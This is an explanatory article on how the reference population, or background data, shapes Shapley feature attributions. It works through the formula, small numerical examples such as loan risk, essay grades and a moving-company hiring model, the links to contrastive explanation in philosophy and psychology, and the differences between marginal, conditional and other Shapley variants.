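# The reference population in Shapley attributions and the comparison it implies

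## How does a Shapley attribution use a reference population?

Shapley attributions explain individual predictions from a statistical or machine-learning model. The model, f, is any rule that turns a list of features, which are facts about a case, into a number. For example, a bank's model might turn an applicant's income, debts and years in work into a probability of default. The explained input, x, is the case whose prediction is being explained. Each of its features receives an attribution, a positive or negative number representing its part in the prediction.

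The attributions divide up the difference between f(x), the model's output for the explained input, and the reference prediction, which is the model's average output over a set of cases called the reference population. Suppose the bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30%, while the average for past applicants is 12%. The attributions then add up to 18 percentage points. If the reference population is instead a riskier group with an average of 25%, they add up to only 5 points. The mathematics works equally well for any group, so whoever picks the reference population decides whom the applicant is compared with.

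Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, published the rule for dividing the gap in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. Game theory assumed that players can put a value on every prospect before them. Shapley pointed out that having to play a game is itself a prospect, so the theory needed a way to value games. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as what the player can expect to add to a randomly assembled coalition. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the rule to predictions, with the features as the players and the change in the model's output as the payoff. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, and proposed Shapley values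 as the standard for all of them. They named their version SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is also the name of the popular software package that grew out of it.

### The formula

Imagine revealing the features of x to the model one at a time. Let N be the full set of n features, let S be any subset of them, and let v(S) be the model's output when it has only the features in S to go on. (How a model can produce an output from half its features is a real problem, and the next part deals with it.) When feature i joins S, the output moves from v(S) to v(S ∪ {i}), and that movement is the feature's contribution to S. It usually depends on which features were there already. The Shapley formula takes a weighted average over all the possibilities:

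φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i and |S| is the number of features in S. The weight looks arbitrary, but it comes from counting. There are n! orders in which n features can arrive. Feature i arrives immediately after the members of S, and before everyone else, in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of those orders, because the members of S can come in any order before it and the remaining features in any order after it. So there is an equivalent and friendlier version:

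φᵢ = the average, over all n! orders, of the change in output when feature i arrives

A Shapley attribution hides features in combination because hiding them one at a time can miss their contribution to a prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of a rule that returns 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 1, hiding either one leaves the answer at 1, so a one-at-a-time test gives both zero credit for a result they produced.

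Averaging over orders avoids this. With both inputs hidden, the expected answer is 3/4, since three of the four combinations return 1. Whichever input is revealed first raises the answer from 3/4 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half of 1/4, or 1/8. The reference population in this example is the four combinations, counted equally.

An exact Shapley attribution can take a lot of computation. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates the average from a sample of the subsets or orders.

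### Filling in the absent features

The term v(S) is awkward because a typical trained model needs a value for every feature. The bank's model, for example, can't compute a risk of default from income alone.

One solution is to train a separate model for every subset of features, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in earlier work. Ten features require 1,024 models, and the bank uses only one of them. The usual solution keeps the original model and fills the empty slots with values from a reference case, r. This hybrid input has the values of x for the features in S and the values of r for the rest. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, call it a composite input. The hybrid is r when S is empty and x when S contains every feature. Any other S gives a constructed case that may match nobody in the data, such as one that combines one applicant's income with another's debts.

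A small model shows the whole procedure. Let f = 2·x₁ + x₁·x₂, let the explained input be (1, 1), and let the reference be the single case (0, 0). A reference of one case is called a baseline. Two features allow four hybrids:

| Features taken from x | Hybrid input | Model output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ only | (1, 0) | 2 |
| x₂ only | (0, 1) | 0 |
| both | (1, 1) | 3 |

If x₁ arrives first, the output rises from 0 to 2, then to 3 when x₂ arrives, so x₁ contributes 2 and x₂ contributes 1. If x₂ arrives first, the output stays at 0 because x₁ is still 0, which makes the product 0. The output then rises to 3 when x₁ arrives, so x₁ contributes 3 and x₂ contributes 0. Averaging the two orders gives attributions of 2.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

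That split makes sense because the term 2·x₁ depends only on x₁ and supplies 2 of the 3 points, so x₁ gets those 2 points. The product x₁·x₂ supplies the last point, which needs both features, so each gets half.

### Why the attributions add up, and where the reference comes in

The two attributions sum to 3, which is exactly f(x) − f(r). This property is called efficiency, and it holds for every model. In any one order, the contributions are the steps on a path from the reference prediction to f(x), and the intermediate outputs cancel: (2 − 0) + (3 − 2) = 3 − 0. Every order has the same start and the same finish, so every order has the same total, and the average must have it too. In general:

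φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅) = f(x) − reference prediction

Efficiency fixes the total and leaves the division open. The reference affects both, and it does so through separate routes. It sets the starting prediction, and it also supplies the filler in every hybrid except x itself. Trying other baselines in the same small model pulls the two effects apart:

| Baseline r | f(r) | Gap to f(x) = 3 | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
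|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two baselines have the same output, so the gap is 3 both times, but it is divided differently. With (0, 1) as the baseline, the filler for x₂ is 1, the same as in x, so revealing x₂ changes nothing and x₁ receives all 3 points. Two references can therefore give the same reference prediction but different attributions. With (1, 0), the starting prediction changes as well, and there is only 1 point to divide.

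A population of many reference cases adds one more average. For each subset S, the software builds a hybrid from every reference case r and averages the outputs:

v(S) = the average of f(hybrid of x and r) over all r in the reference population

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, show that the resulting attributions equal the average of the attributions against each reference case on its own. Take (0, 0) and (1, 0) as a population of two. The reference prediction is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. The attribution of x₁ is (2.5 + 0)/2 = 1.25 and that of x₂ is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. They sum to 2, which is 3 − 1, as efficiency requires. (This is the recipe when every reference case may supply filler for every subset; one variant of the method restricts which cases may do so.)

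For a linear model, one that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, all of this collapses into a single line, which Lundberg and Lee give for features treated as independent:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average of feature i in the reference population)

Suppose a credit score rises by 3 points for each year in the current job. If the reference population averages six years, an applicant with four years gets an attribution of 3 × (4 − 6) = −6 for job tenure. The attribution is negative even though four years add 12 points to the score, because the average reference applicant gets 18 points.

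For a given v, Shapley values are the only division that satisfies efficiency and three other conditions: features that always contribute equally get equal shares, a feature that never contributes gets zero, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares for each game. They are often called the unique fair division for this reason. But the proof takes v as given, and v already depends on the reference population. Merrick and Taly compared several methods that are all justified by this uniqueness result, and found that they gave markedly different attributions for the same prediction, even without sampling error, because they filled in the absent features differently.

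### What users supply as background data

In software, the reference population is called background data. The user passes it to the program as a table of cases, along with the model. According to SHAP's documentation, most models can't handle missing values, so the program simulates a missing feature by replacing its value with the values it has in the background data. If the table is a single row of zeros, the program sets each missing feature to zero.

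For small problems, the same documentation allows the reference population to be the whole training set, the cases from which the model learned. For larger ones, it suggests using a single reference value or summarising the cases with k-means, which sorts them into k clusters and represents each cluster by its centre. A centre is a kind of average, so it may not match any actual person.

Analysts shrink the table to reduce running time, because the method builds a separate hybrid for each background row and each subset of features. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained 9,000 credit cases with 100 background rows and 1,024 subsets, or about 920 million hybrid inputs. The run took roughly 24 hours on one graphics processor. In an example from InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations*, even a table of 455 training rows from a breast cancer dataset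 triggers a warning that suggests sampling or clustering the rows first.

Most people use a sample as the reference population, often a small one. Hwang and colleagues chose 100 rows because SHAP's own tutorials widely use that number. The component of SHAP that fills in features for ordinary tables also draws 100 random rows from any larger table unless the user raises the limit, so someone who passes 50,000 past applicants may be comparing with only 100 of them. For models built from decision trees, SHAP recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows. If the user supplies none, SHAP uses a record of how many training cases went down each branch, so there is a reference population even when nobody has chosen one. ModelOriented, which hosts a similar package for the R programming language, says the reference is typically 50 to 500 training rows, or a single row of "off" values where the data have a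 natural one, as images of handwritten digits do.

A random sample of the training set estimates the attributions that the full training set would give, whereas cluster centres define a different reference population and therefore different attributions. Hwang and colleagues found that k-means made attributions vary less between runs, but that they could be far from those computed with the full training set.

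An explanation based on a random background sample can change from one run to the next. In one example, a model gives a loan applicant an adverse prediction with high confidence. One run of the explanation ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run for the same model and applicant instead ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. The background sample may not be the only cause, since the program also picks subsets of features at random and the experiment did not fully control that step. Still, a hundred random rows only roughly represent a population, and a single run doesn't show how rough the approximation is.

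### What a positive attribution means

A positive attribution means that the feature raised the model's output relative to the reference. Whether that is good for the person depends on what the output measures. Merrick and Taly use a toy model that scores applicants for a job with a moving company from 0 ("no hire") to 1 ("hire"), so a positive attribution favours the applicant. Chen and colleagues explain a model of the risk of dying within 15 years, where a positive attribution means a higher predicted risk. Some credit studies explain a score for approval and others a probability of default, so "income: +0.08" helps the applicant in the first case and hurts them in the second.

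The person explaining a prediction can often choose which outcome to explain. Štrumbelj and Kononenko open with a model that gives a Titanic passenger a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being a woman makes the largest contribution in her favour. They note that one could just as well explain the outcome "did not survive". For a model that outputs the probability of one of two outcomes, switching to the other replaces f with 1 − f. This reverses the sign of every difference between two outputs, so every attribution also changes sign but keeps the same size.

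A usable report of an attribution also names the output and the scale, as in "+0.5 in the log-odds of default". For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular package for tree models, SHAP by default explains the log-odds. This is the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. An attribution of +0.5 on that scale multiplies the odds by about 1.65, rather than adding 50 percentage points to the probability.

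## Why is the reference a "compared with whom?" question?

An attribution is relative to a reference, even after its output and scale are specified. A borrower who learns that short job tenure raised their risk of default can reasonably ask what level it was raised from. Philosophers and psychologists were studying how explanations depend on comparisons well before anyone applied Shapley's rule to predictions, and much of the case for deliberately choosing a reference population comes from their work.

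### Why-questions and their foils

Most why-questions imply a comparison. Miller (2019), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research on how people explain things to each other and concluded that they explain an event relative to another event that did not occur. They ask "Why P rather than Q?", even if nobody mentions Q. This is a contrastive question, and Q is its foil. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than the window" or "rather than Michael opening it". "Because the room was stuffy" answers the first question well. It answers the second poorly, because opening a window would also have let in some air, and it doesn't answer the third.

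The philosopher Peter Lipton used foils to sort useful causes from useless ones. *Contrastive Explanation* (Lipton, 1990) starts from the view that we explain a phenomenon by giving its causes, but an event has many causes, and most of them explain nothing to the person asking. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton uses the example of a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. They needn't disagree, because the drought may explain why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food may explain why there is one in India rather than in other countries.

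Lipton's test compares a case where the effect occurred with a foil case where it did not, and looks for a cause in the first that has no counterpart in the second. Steroids can explain why a runner beat a clean rival, but not why he beat another steroid user. A Shapley attribution against a single baseline passes a version of this test, since a feature with the same value in x and r gets zero. (The parallel is only with the model's inputs, which may or may not cause anything in the world.) Lipton left open what to say when the cases differ in several ways and some of the differences have opposing effects, as is nearly always true of two loan applicants. Shapley's formula gives a definite division of the difference in the model's output for such cases, but nothing in Lipton's account favours that division over another.

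In *Norm Theory*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller (1986) traced the foil to the asker's sense of what is normal. They argue that someone who asks why John was angry is implying that it was normal for him not to be. In one of their examples, a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips and his doctor blames the ulcer. The wife is comparing that day with all the other days on which he had the ulcer and felt fine, whereas the doctor is comparing him with other people. In Shapley terms, the wife and the doctor are explaining the same input against different reference populations.

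Kahneman and Miller also describe a 1981 experiment in which student and graduate nurses explained why they had gone into nursing. Students more often mentioned the profession ("it is a respected profession"), and graduates more often mentioned themselves ("I like people"). The difference vanished when the question specified a comparison. Both groups talked mostly about nursing when the question added "rather than some other profession", and mostly about themselves when it added "when most of your friends did not". The two groups had probably understood the original question differently, while believing much the same things about their choice. The experiment is about conversation and doesn't test whether people read a chart of attributions in the same way.

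In norm theory, Kahneman and Miller also argue that people work out what was normal after the event, because each event brings its own alternatives to mind. Shapley software, however, usually compares every applicant with the same background table, such as a hundred random training rows, whatever was surprising about the case.

Philosophers disagree about whether explanation is contrastive. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes the views that all scientific explanations are contrastive, that none are, and that the dispute is merely about language. Whichever view is right, Shapley attributions always have the reference prediction as a foil, because the efficiency property makes them sum to the difference between the model's prediction and the reference prediction.

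### From the psychology to a procedure

Merrick and Taly brought these ideas to Shapley attributions, which explain the difference between a prediction and the reference predictions. Most of the methods they examined differ only in their reference cases, so each already makes a contrast, usually one that a programmer picked. People explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one, and what counts as normal depends on the context and on who is asking. Merrick and Taly conclude that the reference should be an explicit input to the method, chosen by the person who wants the explanation.

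Their example is a program that grades students' work and gives one submission a B+. They say that submission should be compared with those that got an A−, the next grade up, instead of with all the submissions.

Suppose the program scores an essay as 6 times its rating for argument plus 4 times its rating for use of sources. Suppose also that the B+ essay has ratings of 8 and 9, so it scores 84, and the average essay has ratings of 6 and 7, so it scores 64. Compared with all essays, argument gets 6 × (8 − 6) = +12 and sources get 4 × (9 − 7) = +8. These attributions correctly explain why the essay did better than average, but they don't help a student who wants to know why it missed an A−.

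The psychology shows that an explanation with the wrong foil will miss what puzzled the asker. This partly supports letting the asker choose the comparison, but it doesn't show that the asker's choice is always the one that matters. An auditor and a rejected applicant may have different and equally good questions about the same decision. Even the A− is a guess about what the student expected. A student who expected a C would want to know what lifted the essay above the C papers.

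Merrick and Taly turn the argument into a procedure called "formulate, approximate, explain". The *formulate* step is to write a contrastive question that specifies the reference population. For example, the question "Why did this essay get a B+ rather than an A−?" makes the A− essays the reference population.

To *approximate* is to draw a sample of those cases and compute the attributions against each one separately. With 200 sampled A− essays, every feature has 200 attributions. Ordinary software goes straight to their average. Merrick and Taly keep the whole set, which allows them to estimate how far the average might be off because of sampling. For N sampled references, the 95% confidence interval for a feature's average attribution is:

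average attribution ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the N attributions) / √N

They tried this on a model of hourly bicycle rentals, explaining a prediction of 210 rentals. With 100 random references, the hour of the day had an average attribution of −10, but the interval ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. That is rather worrying for anyone who relies on the usual hundred background rows. With the full test set, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1. A narrow interval means only that the sample represents its population well, not that it was the right population to sample.

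To *explain* is to summarise the attributions for the reader. The summary can be the average with its interval, a few representative comparisons, or separate averages for clusters of reference cases that give similar attributions. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread before relying on the average, because positive and negative attributions can cancel out.

### A foil that nobody expected

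Someone who skips the first step and uses the software's default still gets a contrast with the average prediction. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that the average can be a strange foil. People ask for explanations when an outcome differs from what they expected. If no possible case has a prediction equal to the average, nobody who understood the situation would have expected that prediction.

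The bank from earlier can easily be in this position. Suppose half of the past applicants had a risk of 2% and the other half 22%. The software compares the applicant's 30% with the average of 12%, but no past applicant had a risk near 12%. A loan officer who knew the customers might ask why this applicant's risk wasn't 2%, or why it was higher than even the 22% group's. They would only ask why it was 30% rather than 12% because the software had made that comparison.

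The second part of the objection seems stronger, to the extent that norm theory is right. Kahneman and Miller describe an observer who knows that Marty loved his aunt and tends to show his feelings. The observer is surprised when Marty doesn't cry at her funeral, even if Marty rarely cries and nobody else is crying. The observer's foil is an imagined Marty, made up on the spot, who matches nothing in anyone's experience. So a foil doesn't have to match a real case, but somebody has to have had it in mind, which is often not true of an average over a training set.

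Kumar and colleagues themselves offer a reply, drawn from Merrick and Taly's framework. A population attribution is an average of one-to-one attributions, so we can read it as a set of answers to "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?", one for each reference case r. For the bank, the 18-point gap is the average of a 28-point gap with the 2% applicants and an 8-point gap with the 22% applicants. Each gap compares the applicant with a real person who received a real prediction.

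This reply justifies the individual comparisons, but it does less for the single list of attributions that most users see. The list combines answers to two questions that the loan officer would have kept separate. That may do little harm if the same features set the applicant apart from both groups. Otherwise, the list may answer neither question well, and the officer would do better to choose one group. The reply works best when the reference is one case or a fairly uniform group, and somebody still has to choose it. As Kumar and colleagues point out, it also doesn't solve the problem with hybrid inputs, which may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

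Kumar and colleagues make a further point that applies even when the reference is a single case. A Shapley value averages many small contrasts, each between a hybrid input with the feature and one without it, but people are more selective about the contrasts they use to explain something. Kumar and colleagues quote an example from Tim Miller's review about a species of beetle whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if the beetle has either of two mutations. To explain why a beetle has longer wings than one whose wings wouldn't change, people prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary, over the mutations, neither of which is necessary on its own. Kumar and colleagues say this preference conflicts with splitting the result additively among the temperature and both mutations.

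Running the calculation makes the disagreement look smaller. Let the output be 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, and take a beetle with the right temperature and both mutations. If the baseline beetle has none of the three, temperature changes the output from 0 to 1 in four of the six possible orders, so it gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. The necessary cause gets the largest share, although the mutations also get some credit and a person might not have mentioned them. If the baseline is instead a beetle with both mutations that grew up at the wrong temperature, temperature gets the full 1 and the mutations get 0. Choosing the reference case can therefore do some of the selecting that people do when they explain things. This won't always be possible, because the data may not contain a suitable reference case, and the formula still averages over orders whenever the two cases differ in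 several ways.

### Naming the outcome leaves the cases open

The word "foil" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A foil outcome is the result the asker had in mind, such as an A− or an approved loan. Foil cases are the particular essays or people with that result, whose values fill in the hybrid inputs. People who ask a contrastive question in ordinary language usually name only the outcome, but the Shapley formula requires the cases.

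Many different groups can share an outcome. In the essay example, the student could compare the B+ essay with other students' A− essays or with their own earlier A− essays, much as the doctor and the wife did with the indigestion. Suppose the two groups have the following average ratings:

| Reference essays | Average argument | Average sources | Reference prediction | Attribution of argument | Attribution of sources |
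|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All essays | 6 | 7 | 64 | +12 | +8 |
| Other students' A− essays | 9.5 | 8.5 | 91 | −9 | +2 |
| The student's own A− essays | 8.5 | 10 | 91 | −3 | −4 |

The last two rows have the same foil outcome and the same reference prediction, so both have 7 points to explain. This student should worry about argument when compared with other students, but was a little careless with sources when compared with their own best work. Neither the question "Why not an A−?" nor the model determines which comparison to use.

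Lipton's account suggests one way to choose foil cases. He argues that when we ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, we often care only about Smith, and want to know what would have been different had he stayed well. Nobody can observe that other Smith, so Jones stands in for him. The best foils are then people who resemble the explained case in the respects the asker would hold fixed, but who got the other outcome. Norm theory similarly holds that the alternatives an event brings to mind share whatever features people treat as unchangeable. But which features to hold fixed is again up to the asker, and the choice matters because comparing a rejected loan applicant with approved applicants who have the same income can't show whether income mattered.

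The foil outcome can also enter the calculation separately from the foil cases. Pliatsika (2026), in *We need to explain our explanations*, returns to the B+ essay to make this distinction. Using A− students as the reference population determines which values go into the hybrid inputs. Changing the explained output from the grade to a yes-or-no variable for "received an A−" determines which hybrids count as a success. A feature that lifts a hybrid from a C to a B then gets no credit for that change, because neither grade is an A−.

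Pliatsika tried both changes on an artificial dataset of 28,000 people applying to audition for a survival show. Anyone with a muscle-mass score of 50 or less gets a "no", and anyone above 100 gets a "yes". Men in between get a "maybe", but women get one only if their height score is above 50. The task is to explain the "no" given to a woman with a muscle-mass score of 91 and a height score of 47. Her agent wants to know why she didn't get at least a "maybe".

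When the reference is the whole training set and the model's ordinary output is being explained, muscle mass has the largest attribution, and gender also has a high one. Pliatsika then used only the people who got a "maybe" as the reference, and explained whether a person got a "maybe". Muscle mass dropped out and gender became the main reason. The second result fits the agent's question much better, because the woman's muscle mass was already in the right range, and she would have got a "maybe" if she had been a man with the same muscle mass.

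Pliatsika changed the reference and the output together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects, but for muscle mass, at least, we can separate them using the rules. Everyone with a "maybe" has a muscle mass between 50 and 100, and so does she, so replacing theirs with hers never changes the decision. The new reference alone therefore brings that attribution to zero, whichever output one explains.

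A reference population needn't involve a foil outcome. In another of Pliatsika's examples, a model predicts whether Californians earn more than $50,000, and the explained input is a 28-year-old federal employee with an associate's degree, a two-year college qualification. Her predicted income is lower, and the question is how a higher degree would affect it. When the reference changes from the whole population to full-time federal employees with at least an associate's degree, education becomes much more important. This increase partly reflects the selection rule, which leaves out everyone with less education than she has and so makes education one of the main ways she can differ from the group. The attribution also describes how the model responds to that difference, not how another degree would affect her salary.

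Questions about what to change call for a counterfactual explanation, which looks for a minimal change to the input that would have led to a different outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often confuse this with a contrastive explanation, which clarifies the difference between two outcomes. Choosing approved applicants as the reference gives a contrastive explanation but doesn't by itself give a counterfactual one.

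### A template for the question

Pliatsika proposes a general form for the question behind any Shapley calculation. In plain words, it is: how do these features contribute to this case getting this outcome, relative to the outcome one would expect from these hypothetical reference cases? To use it, an analyst has to fill in the features, the explained case, the output and the source of the reference cases. (Pliatsika also proposes a card for reporting these choices to the reader.)

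In the bank example, a first attempt at the question might be "How do income, debts and years in work contribute to this applicant's 30% risk of default, relative to the 12% expected for past applicants?" This is clearer than "Why 30%?" and states the average, so a reader can object that nobody expected 12%. The template doesn't answer that objection, but it makes the problem easier to notice.

The bank's version is still incomplete. The "hypothetical" cases that the model scores along the way are mostly hybrids, and "past applicants" doesn't specify how to build them. When the applicant's income is present and their debts are absent, the program could fill in the debts of any past applicant, or only of those with the same income. Pliatsika treats the rule for filling in absent values as part of the question, so two analysts with the same model, applicant and background table can still be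 asking different questions.

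## What question does each Shapley variant answer?

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat the reference and the rule for filling in absent features as separate choices. The reference answers "Compared to what?", and the rule answers "What does feature absence mean?"

The table below gives five rules that researchers have proposed or studied. The hybrid input h(r, S) takes the features in S from the explained input x and the rest from r. R is a case picked at random.

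| Variant | v(S) | Source of the absent values | Question in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | f(h(r, S)) | One chosen case, r | Why this prediction rather than r's? |
| Marginal Shapley | average of f(h(R, S)) | Any reference case, which supplies all the absent values together | Why this prediction rather than the population's average? |
| Independent draws | average of f(h(R, S)) | A separate reference case for each absent feature | Why this prediction rather than the average if the population's features were unrelated? |
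| Uniform draws | average of f(h(R, S)) | Every possible combination of values, equally often | Why this prediction rather than the average over all possible inputs? |
| Conditional Shapley | average of f(R) over the cases that match x on S | Only reference cases that share the features in S | How does the expected prediction change as each fact about this case becomes known? |

Papers use different names for these variants. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Marginal Shapley "random baseline Shapley". Others call it "interventional" because the program intervenes on the model's inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) uses "marginal" because "interventional" could suggest a change in the real world, such as a pay rise. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, uses "interventional" in that real-world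 sense for another variant, in which the absent features respond to the present ones as they would in life.

The term "SHAP value" is also ambiguous. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule, but offered an optional simplification that treats features as independent, which gives the marginal rule. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for Conditional Shapley, attributes the marginal rule's lasting popularity to simpler computation and easy-to-use software. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of SHAP's program for tree models use the marginal rule by default.

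The independent-draws rule is usually called QII, for Quantitative Input Influence, a method from Datta, Sen and Zick's *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. Merrick and Taly describe QII as drawing each absent feature separately, but the original definition draws the replaced features together. For one person's score, this gives the same attributions as Marginal Shapley.

Drawing each feature separately can change even the total attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies two yes-or-no features. Half the population is at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1), so the average output is 0.5. Drawing the features separately makes all four combinations equally common, which lowers the average to 0.25. The gap to explain for (1, 1) therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

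Uniform draws come from Štrumbelj and Kononenko, whose method later papers call IME. They weighted all feature values equally to avoid assuming that some matter more than others, so rare values count as much as common ones. Merrick and Taly explained a low score from a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Capital gains received an attribution of −0.79 under uniform draws, compared with −0.03 under the marginal rule. The person had no capital gains, like more than 90% of people in the data. A uniform draw over possible amounts is almost never exactly zero, so the explanation compared the person with hypothetical people who nearly all had capital gains.

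### Why a population attribution is an average

The first four variants have the same value function except for where R comes from. This makes each of them an average of Baseline Shapley attributions, as Merrick and Taly prove from the linearity of Shapley values. Let p(r) be the probability of reference case r. Then:

v(S) = Σ_r p(r) × f(h(r, S))

Let w(S) be the weight that the Shapley formula gives to subset S. Substituting this v into the formula gives:

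φᵢ = Σ_S w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

= Σ_S w(S) × Σ_r p(r) × [f(h(r, S ∪ {i})) − f(h(r, S))]

= Σ_r p(r) × { Σ_S w(S) × [f(h(r, S ∪ {i})) − f(h(r, S))] }

The last step only changes the order of addition. The expression in braces is feature i's Baseline Shapley attribution against r, so the population attribution is the average of these attributions, weighted by p(r). The proof works only if p(r) is the same for every subset S, because otherwise p(r) couldn't move outside the inner sum.

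Feature i gets zero attribution under all four rules if the model doesn't use it. The inputs h(r, S ∪ {i}) and h(r, S) differ only in that feature, so the model's output is the same for both, and every difference in the formula is zero.

### Two hiring rules at a moving company

Merrick and Taly compare the variants on a moving-company example adapted from Datta and colleagues. The company records each applicant's sex and whether they are a good lifter. One model recommends every man, and the other recommends only men who are good lifters.

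| Applicant | Share of applicants | Men-only model | Men-who-lift model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not a good lifter | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, good lifter | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Man, not a good lifter | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Man, good lifter | 50% | 1 | 1 |

The explained input is a man who is a good lifter, so both models output 1 for him. The next table shows his Baseline Shapley attributions against each possible reference case and the weight of that case under each rule. Each pair lists sex first, then lifting.

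| Reference case | Men-only model | Men-who-lift model | Marginal weight | Independent weight | Uniform weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not a good lifter | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Woman, good lifter | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Man, not a good lifter | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Man, good lifter | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The independent weights come from multiplying the separate shares. For example, 10% of applicants are women and 50% are good lifters, so a woman who is a good lifter gets a weight of 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, although no such person applied.

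Each attribution is a weighted average of a column. For the men-who-lift model under the marginal rule, sex gets 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, and lifting gets 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.45. Under independent draws, sex gets 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.075, and lifting gets 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.475. Under uniform draws, both get 0.25 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.375.

In conditional Shapley, the men-only model's average score is 0.9 when nothing is known about the applicant. Learning that the applicant is a man raises it to 1. So does learning that he is a good lifter, because every good lifter who applied is a man. Whichever fact comes first therefore gets the full 0.1 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 0.05 across the two orders.

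For the men-who-lift model, the average starts at 0.5. Knowing that the person is a man raises it to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, the share of men who are good lifters. Knowing that he is a good lifter raises it to 1. Sex adds 0.056 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to 0.028. Lifting adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.444 if it comes second, which averages to 0.472.

| Rule | Men-only model: sex, lifting | Men-who-lift model: sex, lifting |
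|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.45 |
| Independent draws | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| Uniform draws | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |
| Conditional | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |

Merrick and Taly find several of these results counterintuitive. The men-who-lift model treats its two features alike, and the applicant has both, yet only uniform draws give the features equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar complaint about a model that adds two features.

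Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) reply in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that unequal credit is reasonable, because the value further from its average does more to move the output away from its average. This seems right for the movers if the question is why this man scored higher than the typical applicant. Nine applicants in ten are men, so being a man barely sets him apart. Someone who expects equal credit is probably comparing him with someone else, such as a woman who isn't a good lifter, and that baseline gives each feature 0.5.

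### A comparison group that narrows

Conditional Shapley gives lifting an attribution of 0.05 in the men-only model. The other rules cannot reproduce this result with any reference population, because they average Baseline Shapley attributions, and lifting gets zero against every baseline.

Conditional Shapley instead changes the comparison group as features become known. Sundararajan and Najmi describe this as repeatedly deleting rows from a table. For the bank's applicant, the program starts with all past applicants and averages their predicted risks. It then keeps only those with the same income as the applicant and averages again, then only those who also have the same debts, and so on until everyone left matches the applicant on every feature. A feature's contribution is the change in the average when the program applies that filter. In the proof's notation, p(r) now depends on S.

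The attributions still add up to the prediction minus the population's average, as they do with Marginal Shapley. But the intermediate steps compare groups of people, such as good lifters and applicants in general, rather than hybrids with and without a feature.

If the applicant's income, debts and years in work are each unique in the table, filtering for an exact match on any one of them removes everyone else. Whichever feature comes first is then credited with the entire 18-point gap, so each of the three averages 6 points across the possible orders, no matter how the model works. Sundararajan and Najmi showed this with a linear model of diabetes progression, where adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten features' attributions identical.

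One remedy is to accept near matches. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, got different attributions, and found no clear reason to prefer either tolerance. Another remedy is to fit a statistical model of how the features vary together. Either way, a conditional attribution depends on assumptions about the data as well as on the model being explained.

Sundararajan and Najmi also prove a lemma that seems to reconcile the two approaches. For any x and any baseline r, they construct a population in which Conditional Shapley comes as close as one likes to Baseline Shapley. Each feature independently takes its value from x with a tiny probability ε and from r otherwise. Among the cases that match x on S, nearly all the other features then come from r, which is almost exactly the Baseline Shapley hybrid.

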